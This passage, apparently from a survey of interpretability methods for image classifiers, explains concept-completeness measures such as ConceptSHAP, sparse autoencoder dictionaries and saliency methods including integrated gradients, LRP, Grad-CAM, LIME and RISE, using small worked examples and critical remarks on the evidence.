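| Compact, not exclusive | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Exclusive, not compact | 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the upper row, each channel is active in one place, but it is the same place, so a person can't tell which channel accounts for it. In the lower row, one channel accounts for each position, but both maps are in pieces. (The entropy across channels in the upper row refers to the one active position.)

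Entropy across positions is also a poor measure of connectedness. The maps 1 1 0 0 and 1 0 1 0 both have an entropy of 1 bit, although only the first has its activity in one connected region. A channel that responds to roads would score badly because roads are large.

A model often cannot have both properties in full. Softmax activates a channel at every position, even where there is nothing of interest. With 20 channels in one group and a 14 by 14 grid, each channel must be active at almost ten positions on average. The filters of Zhang and colleagues can have a single peak each because ReLU lets them all output zero over most of the image.

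Prototype networks have adopted both ideas. PIP-Net's softmax makes channels compete at each position, as in the unsupervised bottleneck. ProtoPool favours compact matches by subtracting the average of a prototype's similarity map from its maximum. If the maximum is 4, a prototype with an average of 0.5 scores 3.5, while one that matches almost everywhere, with an average of 3.5, scores 0.5.

Like compactness, exclusivity rules out some meaningful channels, because only one exclusive channel can be active at each position. A car's tyre is part of a wheel and is also made of rubber, but in a single one-hot group, the wheel channel and the rubber channel can't both be active at the tyre. A second group would allow both, but the meaning might then depend on the combination again.

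## Whether a set of concepts is complete

A list of readable clusters or concepts may leave out something the network uses. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) describe a perfect cluster as one that contains every image showing a concept and no others, with no second cluster representing the same concept. They accept that real data and clustering methods can't achieve this. Even a list of perfect clusters could be incomplete. For example, a bird classifier might have perfect clusters for heads, wings and legs and still depend on the water in the background to recognise a gull.

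Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure how complete a set of concepts is. They leave a trained network unchanged, look for a set of concept directions in one of its layers, and test how accurately the network can classify images using only the information in those directions.

### The completeness score

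The method divides the network at the chosen layer. The first part turns an image into d channel values at each of T positions. The fifth convolutional stage of VGG-16, for example, has 49 positions with 512 values each. The second part, h, turns these values into class probabilities.

A concept is a direction in the space of channel values, given by a list of d weights whose squares add up to 1. It can draw on many channels, so the method suits distributed representations. In the earlier example of three mixed channels, a cat's head produced the values (4, 4, 0), a leg (4, 0, 4) and a wheel (0, 4, 4). No single channel is active only at the head, but with each list scaled to length 1, the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives a score of 1 at a head and only 0.5 at a leg or a wheel.

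Three steps turn an image into concept scores:

1. At each position, multiply the scaled channel values by the concept's weights and add up the products.
2. Set any result below a threshold β to zero, because a low value means only that the concept is absent.
3. Divide the scores at each position by their overall length.

With m concepts, this gives m scores at each of the T positions. A small trainable network, g, converts them back into a block of the original shape, which h then classifies as usual. Yeh and colleagues used a g with two layers and 500 hidden units. The completeness score is

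(accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

The accuracy from the concepts alone is the highest that any g can achieve, and chance is the accuracy of random guessing. If accuracy is 90 per cent for the model, 74 per cent for the concepts alone and 10 per cent for random guessing, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80.

Sometimes the completeness score doesn't rise until the last concept is added. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two properties is present, and each is independently present in half the images. Knowing only the first property is no better than guessing, so the first concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1. Earlier methods ranked each concept by how much a small step in its direction would change the output. Yeh and colleagues point out that such a ranking can miss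 combinations like this one, and that ten highly ranked concepts may not be enough to explain the predictions.

### Finding the concepts and dividing the score

To find the concepts, Yeh and colleagues adjust the directions and g together so as to maximise

log-probability of the correct label + λ₁ × consistency − λ₂ × overlap

Consistency is the average similarity between each concept and the K training-image patches closest to it, where K is half the average number of images in a class. Overlap is the average similarity between pairs of different concepts. The first term favours a sufficient set of concepts, the consistency term favours concepts with closely matching examples, and the overlap term keeps the concepts distinct. As in ProtoPNet, similarity is computed from the network's channel values, so matching patches may not look alike to a person.

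ConceptSHAP, their measure of each concept's importance, uses the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among participants. It adds the concepts one at a time in every possible order and averages each concept's gain in completeness across those orders. If concept 1 alone has a completeness of 0.5, concept 2 alone 0.4 and both together 0.8, the calculation is as follows.

| Order | Gain from concept 1 | Gain from concept 2 |
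|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 first | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Concept 2 first | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a score among concepts that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts receive equal shares, a concept that never raises the score receives nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of the shares for each score. Because of the last property, Yeh and colleagues can calculate shares for each class that average to the overall shares.

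In the example of the two properties, each concept receives a share of 0.5 although neither has any completeness alone. A concept's share also depends on the other concepts in the set. If two duplicate concepts have a completeness of 0.8, whether alone or together, each receives a share of 0.4, so a low share doesn't show that the network makes little use of a concept. Calculating the shares exactly requires the completeness of every subset, and 53 concepts have about 9 × 10¹⁵ subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the shares by regression.

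### Planted shapes, animals and film reviews

To check whether the method finds the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues made images for which they already knew the right concepts. Each of 15 shapes had a probability of one half of appearing in an image, in a random colour and place. The 15 yes-or-no labels depended only on the first five shapes, through rules such as "shape 2 or shape 3, but not both". A network with five convolutional layers learned the labels from 48,000 images and reached an accuracy of 0.999 on 12,000 others.

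They then asked each method for five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two of the five methods, so eight students judged each method. ACE, an earlier method, clusters pieces of images with k-means. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Alignment is how accurately the best-matching directions indicate which of the five shapes are present.

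| Method | Planted shapes found (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ACE with image segments | 2.75 | |
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 0.741 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 0.864 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 0.876 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The other methods failed: some returned the same shape twice, some returned shapes that had no effect on the labels, and one PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten patches. The result is good evidence that the search can work, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew how many concepts to ask for, and each concept was a compact shape that occurred independently of the others.

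They next applied the method to photographs of 50 kinds of animal and an Inception-V3 network with an accuracy of 0.9. They searched for 70 concepts and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. Some concepts were useful for several classes. One showed grass and was important for the squirrel, rabbit and bobcat classes. A list of animal parts would have missed this dependence on background. The set was more complete than the sets from the other methods they tested, and much more complete than a set they found without the first term of the objective.

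For the published version of the paper, Yeh and colleagues also asked ten people to choose which of three patches belonged with four others from the same concept. People chose correctly 73.3 per cent of the time for concepts from the paper's own method, 60 per cent for k-means and 26.7 per cent for PCA, which is below the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Each figure comes from only 30 answers about three concepts, so the paper's method beat k-means by four answers. The lead of both methods over PCA is more convincing.

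In the last experiment, a network classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89. Two of them matched phrases of complaint and two mostly matched praise. The published ConceptSHAP values of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141 add up to 0.90, but by the first property of the Shapley value they should add up to 0.97.

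Yeh and colleagues then added five phrases from a concept to the end of each test review. The average prediction, where 1 is positive, was 0.516 before the additions. It fell to 0.103 and 0.364 with the two negative concepts and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with the two positive ones. Adding random sentences instead gave 0.498, so the added length did not cause these shifts. However, phrases such as "awful in my opinion" would affect any competent sentiment classifier, so the test is weak evidence that these four directions are the ones the network relies on.

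### What a high score leaves open

The definition, taken literally, allows g to be any function. A single concept on a 7 by 7 grid has 49 scores, each either 1 or 0 after the third step, so there are more than 500 trillion possible patterns. An unlimited g could map each pattern to the right label, whatever the concept meant. In practice, g is a network of limited size trained on images, but the completeness score then depends on the network's size and on how well it was trained.

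Yeh and colleagues partly address this by requiring g to map the concept scores back to the layer's activations, which then pass through the unchanged h. They argue that this takes the original model into account, unlike a new classifier trained on the concept scores, and requires less computation. The restriction may be weak, though, because g could itself classify the input from the concept scores and output a typical block of activations for that class, which h would classify correctly.

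In the published NeurIPS reviews of *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), one reviewer listed five choices the method depends on: the design of g, the number of concepts, the weights λ, the layer and the threshold β. The reviewer objected that the paper discussed only the weights with any care. To choose the layer, the draft advised starting near the output and moving to earlier layers until "the user is happy". This reviewer found the response convincing and raised the paper's score, but another was still somewhat concerned about how general the method was. The study with animal patches and the control with random sentences address requests from the second reviewer.

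A complete set may also be unreadable. Yeh and colleagues prove that under very strict assumptions, PCA directions maximise a measure closely related to the completeness score, yet people matched patches from these directions less often than chance. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a highly complete set makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. Another possibility is that the search chose unhelpful directions for information that other directions would express clearly. The researchers advise increasing the weights on consistency and overlap as far as possible while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95.

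A set of concepts can be complete and readable without explaining much. Close to the output, one direction per class would usually be enough for a high score, but "there is a bus here" does not explain how the network recognises a bus. The film-review concepts have nearly the same problem, since two kinds of complaint and two kinds of praise almost restate the label. The unsupervised bottleneck of Losch and colleagues also tended to produce channels that matched whole classes.

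### Factorising the activations

Other methods look for directions that can reconstruct the layer's activations, without using the labels. ICE, from 2021, does this by non-negative matrix factorisation. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example. ICE takes images of one class and arranges their activations in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then approximates this table by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One contains the concept directions, and the other contains the amount of each concept at each position.

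A factorisation can find several concepts at one position. If a position covers both a cat's head and a leg, its channel values might be (8, 4, 4). K-means has to assign it to one cluster, but a factorisation can describe it as one head, (4, 4, 0), plus one leg, (4, 0, 4). The amounts of one concept at all the positions form a map that a person can lay over the image.

When only averaging and a final weighted sum follow the layer, each concept's contribution to the class score is its average amount times a fixed weight. If the class's weights for the three channels are 0.5, 0.25 and −0.25, the head's weight is 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 3 and the leg's is 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 1. With average amounts of 0.2 and 0.1, the head contributes 0.6 and the leg 0.1. These contributions and the network's constant add up exactly to the class score for the rebuilt activations, though that score may differ from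 the original. The contributions explain a single prediction, whereas ConceptSHAP divides one score for a whole dataset.

Kůr and colleagues connect the quality of the rebuilt activations with completeness:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction, fidelity and completeness errors are all root-mean-square differences. The reconstruction error compares the rebuilt activations with the originals, and the fidelity error compares the outputs the network produces from each. The completeness error is the smallest difference from the original outputs that any function of the concepts could achieve. L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a difference between activations. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.3, the fidelity error is at most 0.6. Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees completeness.

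Unlike Yeh and colleagues' definition, this one separates the information in the concepts from the quality of a particular g, and compares the concepts' predictions with the model's outputs rather than with the true labels. When true labels are used, the model and the predictions from its concepts can both be right on 90 per cent of the images, giving a completeness of 1, and still disagree on up to 20 per cent of them.

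Kůr and colleagues tested the inequality on late layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using PCA, non-negative factorisation, k-means and two kinds of autoencoder, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was between a tenth and a quarter of its upper limit, mainly because the network was insensitive to most of the reconstruction errors. They also trained new functions to predict the outputs from the concepts, which reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent compared with rebuilding the activations. A more flexible map therefore recovered little additional information in these layers. The result might be different in layers further from the output, where more of the network's computation remains.

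A set of concepts can also be complete by construction. Multidimensional Concept Discovery, a method from 2023, represents each concept as a group of directions and keeps whatever the concepts do not cover as a residual component. The concepts and the residual together reconstruct the activations exactly, but the residual need not be understandable. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover meaning, which must be evaluated separately.

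Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, attempted such an evaluation without human judges. For each direction, they took the five images that activated it most and used another image network to measure the average similarity between them. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, k-means directions scored higher than single channels, PCA, non-negative factorisation and the best sparse autoencoder (−0.0159 against −0.0188 for the autoencoder, in arbitrary units). The measure agreed only moderately with human judgements, and mainly in early layers, but a method can evidently rebuild activations well without finding the most uniform sets of images.

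### Sparse autoencoders for image models

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds a layer's activations from a set of directions, called a dictionary, but it uses only a few of them for each input. For an activation list x, it computes

z = σ(W₁(x − b)) and x̂ = W₂z + b

The values in z are called latents, and σ sets most of them to zero. In the "TopK" version, σ keeps only the K largest. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b so that x̂ is close to x.

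The autoencoders are trained to be sparse because reconstruction alone can't determine which directions are the concepts. Two directions at right angles carry the same information as the same pair rotated by 30 degrees in their plane, so both pairs are equally complete. A preference for few active latents can favour one pair over the other. However, training starts from random weights and may produce a different dictionary each time, so the names given to latents may carry over between runs no better than the names given to clusters. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trains autoencoders from different random starts and compares how they decompose the same input and what their individual latents respond to. Comparing reconstruction errors would not be enough, since two dictionaries could be equally accurate and have no latent in common.

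In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested how well latents match human-labelled concepts. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2. The concepts were bird attributes in CUB and objects in MS-COCO photographs. They counted a latent as present in an image if its value was above zero, and used the F1 score to compare its presence with the labels. The F1 score is 1 for a perfect match and falls with every miss or false alarm.

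A dictionary may divide one concept among several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also scored groups of up to three. If 100 images show a striped belly and one latent is active on 50 of them and no other images, its F1 score is 0.67. Adding a second latent that is active only on the other 50 raises the group's score to 1. Groups matched the labels better than single latents did for every kind of autoencoder. When a concept is split this way, a person has to inspect several latents to understand it.

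No autoencoder came close to a classifier trained on the labels and the same CLIP outputs, so the outputs contained information about many attributes that did not appear as individual latents. This is a different kind of incompleteness, because it concerns the concepts people use rather than the model's predictions. A dictionary could preserve every prediction and still have no latent for a bird's striped belly.

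A match can also be a coincidence, such as when a latent for water is active on most pictures of ducks. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one property, such as a plain or a spotted breast, and checked the results by hand. The latents for the added property should switch on and those for the removed one should switch off. Their score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. If the "spotted" latents switched on in 40 per cent of pairs and the "plain" latents switched off in 30 per cent, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.7.

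On the birds, larger TopK dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 latents, but their scores on the edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On the COCO photographs, three of the four kinds of autoencoder also responded less reliably to the edits at the largest sizes, although their matches with the labels had improved or held steady. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, though the best size varied with the method and the images. The Matryoshka autoencoder, for example, did best on the COCO edits with 2,048 latents.

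Klotz and colleagues also tested three measures that other researchers use to evaluate autoencoders, applying them to an untrained autoencoder and to random activations. One measure hardly distinguished these from trained autoencoders, a second failed to do so on the bird data, and the third gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. High values on such measures are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary is readable. Their own two measures passed the same checks but depend on the available labels, so a latent that responds reliably to something unlabelled is not counted, even if a person would recognise it immediately.

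## What a saliency map computes

A saliency map scores the pixels or regions of one image by their importance to one output, such as the score for "cat", whereas bottlenecks, clusters and dictionaries describe what is inside a network. Importance has several exact definitions, which can give the same pixel different scores even when the network is the same.

A function of two inputs is enough to show this:

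f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a small network whose output rises with the sum of its two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays there. The inputs could stand for two patches of a photograph, either of which is enough to recognise a cat. The output is 1 when both patches are present, with input (1, 1), and 0 when both are absent, with input (0, 0).

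### The gradient of the class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The size of a weight then shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, but it behaves almost linearly for tiny changes around a given image I₀. The weights of that linear approximation are the gradient:

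w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀

S_c is the score for class c before softmax. After softmax, the probability of class c can also rise because other classes' scores fall. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, so derivatives of −3, 1 and 2 give a saliency of 3. The method has no baseline and needs only one backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.

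The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the score. In a linear classifier, the score is highly sensitive to a pixel with a large weight, but that pixel contributes nothing if its value is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives the contribution in this linear case, and researchers call the product gradient × input.

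Both measures are zero for both inputs of f at (1, 1), because the inputs sum to 2 and a small change to either one leaves the output at 1.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this flat region by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the image x. With a black baseline, the path is a series of pictures that brighten from black to the original. The score for pixel i is

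IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For f, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The derivative with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Each input's score is therefore (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5.

The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of a set of concepts. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradients approximates the integral to within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

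Other paths also give complete scores. A path that first raises x₁ from 0 to 1 and then raises x₂ gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only one that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. They acknowledge that an average over several paths can also do this. The Shapley value is such an average, taken over every order of switching the inputs on. For f, one order gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1, so each input again receives 0.5.

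### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output instead of following a gradient. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of relevance and pass it back one layer at a time. Unit j gives unit i in the layer below

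R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here z_ij is the activation of unit i times its weight to unit j, and z_j is the sum of these products plus unit j's constant. For example, a unit with relevance 6, constant 0 and incoming products 3, 1 and −1 passes back relevances of 6, 2 and −2. The negative share marks evidence against the class. LRP needs one backward pass and no second image for comparison.

The shares can become enormous when z_j is close to zero. One remedy, the ε rule, adds a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator, which absorbs some relevance. Another, the αβ rule, divides the relevance separately among positive and negative products. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so the name doesn't specify a single calculation. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*,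 for example, combines the ε rule in the final layer with the αβ rule in the convolutional layers.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the basic rule reduces to gradient × input if all the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. The rule therefore gives both inputs of f a score of zero and assigns all the relevance to the constants in the network. Bach and colleagues also allow a user to redistribute this relevance among the units. If it is divided equally, each input of f receives 0.5.

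Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with ratios of finite changes, measured from a reference input. Their example network computes h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) and f = 1 − h. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the sum 1 − x₁ − x₂ falls by 2 but h falls by only 1, a ratio of 0.5. Each input caused half of the fall in the sum, so DeepLIFT attributes half of the rise in f, or 0.5, to each.

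Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. A simplified version of their example uses

max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

These are equal whenever x₂ is not negative. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the Shapley-based method SHAP also depends only on the function a network computes. Someone who wants to know how the output depends on the pixels should get the same answer for both networks, but someone studying the intermediate steps might expect different answers.

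### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, computes importance at the last convolutional layer, where channels respond to complex patterns but still have positions. For each channel k, it averages the gradient of the class score y over all positions of the activation map A_k to obtain a weight α_k. The saliency map is

ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

Suppose a layer has two channels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25 for "cat". Their activations are 4 and 0 at one position, and 0 and 2 at another. The weighted sums are 2 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the second into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the map sometimes marked more than the desired class.

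Grad-CAM has no baseline, and its backward pass stops at the chosen layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps were very similar to maps made by covering parts of the image, and took far less computation. They also used the maps to draw a box around the object in ImageNet photographs. With VGG-16, the error for the top prediction was 56.51 per cent, compared with 61.12 per cent for boxes from gradient maps. This tests whether the map locates the object, but the network may also have used other parts of the image.

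A Grad-CAM map is coarse, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply it by a map from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU in the backward pass. Guided Backpropagation maps are detailed but look nearly the same for "cat" and "dog". The combined map therefore gets its distinction between classes from Grad-CAM and its fine detail from a calculation that hardly distinguishes the classes.

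### Removing parts of the image

Perturbation methods change the image and observe the output, so most of them don't need access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square over a photograph and record the probability of the correct class at each position. Every position requires another run of the network. If a function of two inputs outputs 1, and still outputs 1 when either input is removed alone, both inputs score zero.

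LIME removes several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They turn random sets of superpixels grey, run the network on each altered image z, and fit a weighted sum g that predicts the output f(z) from the list z′ of superpixels still present. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

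D is the distance from the original image, and σ controls how quickly an image's influence falls with that distance. The weights in g are the importance scores.

The two inputs of f have four combinations of present and absent, with outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four count equally and g includes a constant, each input has a weight of 0.5 in g. If D² is the number of missing inputs, that weight falls to 0.27 for σ = 1 and to 0.02 for σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the fit gives almost no weight to the case where both inputs are missing, which is the only one in which the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that LIME's samples are not guaranteed to reach beyond the flat region around the image.

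LIME is also slow. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) lists LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain some models, such as one that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

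*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values as importance scores. As with concepts, there are usually too many subsets of features to calculate the values exactly. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Kernel SHAP approximates them by combining Shapley values with a linear fit like LIME's, and assumes that the features are independent and the model is linear.

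*RISE* (2018) multiplies the image by many random masks. Each begins as a small grid with some cells switched off, which the method enlarges to the size of the image and shifts slightly. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the soft edges this creates, a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it:

a_i = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1]

M is the mask, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Both inputs of f score 1, because the output is 1 whenever either is present. If each input is present half the time, a third input with no effect would score 0.75, the average output over all masks. Most of the other methods would give it zero. RISE scores are therefore meaningful only relative to other scores in the same map. RISE is still used, partly because it works on any vision model. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors,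 describes it for this reason.

### Comparing the scores for f

The table gives the score of each input of f at (1, 1). Grad-CAM is missing because f has no channels with activation maps.

| Method | Baseline | Main cost | Score of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | One backward pass | 0 |
| Gradient × input | Zero, implicitly | One backward pass | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Chosen by the user | 20 to 300 gradients | 0.5 |
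| LRP, basic rule | None | One backward pass | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | Chosen by the user | One backward pass | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | Grey square | One run per position | 0 |
| LIME | Usually grey | 1,000 runs by default | 0.5 or less |
| Shapley value | Chosen by the user | One run per subset | 0.5 |
| RISE | Black | One run per mask | 1 |

These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient is zero because a small change to either input has no effect. Occlusion gives zero because neither input is necessary, and RISE gives 1 because each is sufficient without the other. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the credit for the whole output equally, because the inputs play equal parts. A user has to decide which of these things they want to know before a saliency map can be useful.

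Two methods can disagree even when both divide the full change in output among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because the output rises only once both inputs have changed from zero, and each input is the last to change in half of the possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

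### The choice of baseline

The scores from integrated gradients depend on the baseline. For f at (1, 1), the two inputs each score 0.5 with a baseline of (0, 0), but 1/6 and 1/3 with a baseline of (0.5, 0). The second pair adds up to 0.5 instead of 1 because f is already 0.5 at that baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. A black image and an image of random noise both qualify. They suggest that black may have the visual advantage of showing edges more cleanly. But with a black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so a crow's black feathers would receive no importance even if the network relied on them.

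The neutral input depends on the type of data. Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zero image for handwritten digits because their background is zero. For DNA sequences, they used the expected frequencies of the four letters or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on photographs centred on zero, so zero stood for an average colour rather than black.

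Perturbation methods require the same choice when they fill in a removed region. A photograph with grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* fills the region with content from an image generator instead. This makes the altered pictures more realistic, but the map depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

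### From scores to a picture

Several other choices change the saliency map without changing the network, including how to treat the sign of its values. Simonyan and colleagues display absolute values, Grad-CAM removes negative values, and Ribeiro and colleagues highlight only superpixels that favour the class. The histopathology study shows evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue.

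The sign of the scores matters in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, who applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The method gave negative scores to the interior of lesions and positive scores to their edges, and the researchers concluded that the network relied mainly on the edges. A map of absolute values could make the interior and edge look alike, while a map of only the positive values would show the lesion as a ring.

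Scaling a saliency map hides the size of its scores. Bach and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute value, then colour zero green, high positive scores red and negative scores blue. Two maps with the same proportions then look identical, even if one has a maximum of 10 and the other a maximum of 0.01. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test saliency methods by randomising a network's weights or training labels. They also scale their maps, to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that a viewer then can't see that integrated gradients add up to a meaningful total, but they think this doesn't affect how people perceive the pictures.

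Clipping sets all scores above a limit to that limit. If three pixels score 100, 10 and 5, dividing by the maximum gives 1, 0.1 and 0.05, and only the first is easy to see. Clipping at 10 before dividing gives 1, 1 and 0.5, which removes the tenfold difference between the first two pixels.

Smoothing can change the scores themselves. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their saliency maps:

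E_sg(x) = (1/N) × Σ E(x + g_n)

E is the original method, g_n is the noise in copy n and N is the number of copies. For f at (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 brings the sum below 1 in about 8 per cent of copies. The gradient in those copies is 1 for each input, so the average is about 0.08 instead of zero. The result describes a neighbourhood of the image, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the noise.

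Enlarging a coarse map makes it look more detailed than it is. A Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 values has one value for every 256 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Interpolation fills in the rest, so the smooth edge of a bright area does not trace a boundary that the network used. LIME's sharp outlines can also mislead, because they come from the algorithm that divided the image into superpixels. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares several such algorithms on scanned documents, where LIME can only assign importance to the regions they produce.

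### Saliency maps and activation maps

A saliency map shows where the input matters to a score, in one of the senses above, while an activation map shows where a single channel is active, whether or not that affects the score. The two can look alike when laid over a photograph.

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over three photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activity of the channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, both fell when the square covered the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the third photograph, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, but the class probability was sensitive to the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many channels,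 so the most active one does not necessarily determine the label.

Grad-CAM combines activation maps with saliency by summing the maps, weighted by their effect on a class score. The sum no longer shows which channel was active where. Neither activation maps nor saliency maps identify a concept, so a person has to guess which property of a bright region mattered, as with ProtoPNet's matching patches.

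### Training a network to produce better maps

Researchers can also train a network so that its saliency maps take a desired form, much as Zhang and colleagues did with activation maps. Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli (2025), in *Batch-CAM*, add a loss that compares Grad-CAM maps with a prototype for each class. Their prototype is the average of all the images in the class, unlike the image patches in ProtoPNet. Training minimises

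λ_class × classification loss + λ_batch × Σ_c distance(M̄_c, P_c)

P_c is the average image of class c. To obtain M̄_c, the method averages the activation maps and gradients of the images of class c in the current training step, then computes a single Grad-CAM map from them. A variant separately compares each image's map with the prototype. Neither version requires anyone to mark the important pixels.

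Ignesti and colleagues tested three networks on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. They trained each network with the ordinary loss and with six variants of the new loss, combining its two versions with three measures of distance. The batch version was the most accurate in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. On MNIST, it raised the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-V2 network from 99.71 to 99.72 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 rose from 94.82 to 94.99 per cent, but ConvNeXt-V2 did best with the ordinary loss, at 94.79 per cent. With six variants compared against one ordinary loss, a variant would usually come first by chance, so these results show that the new loss did not reduce accuracy, but not that it improved it.

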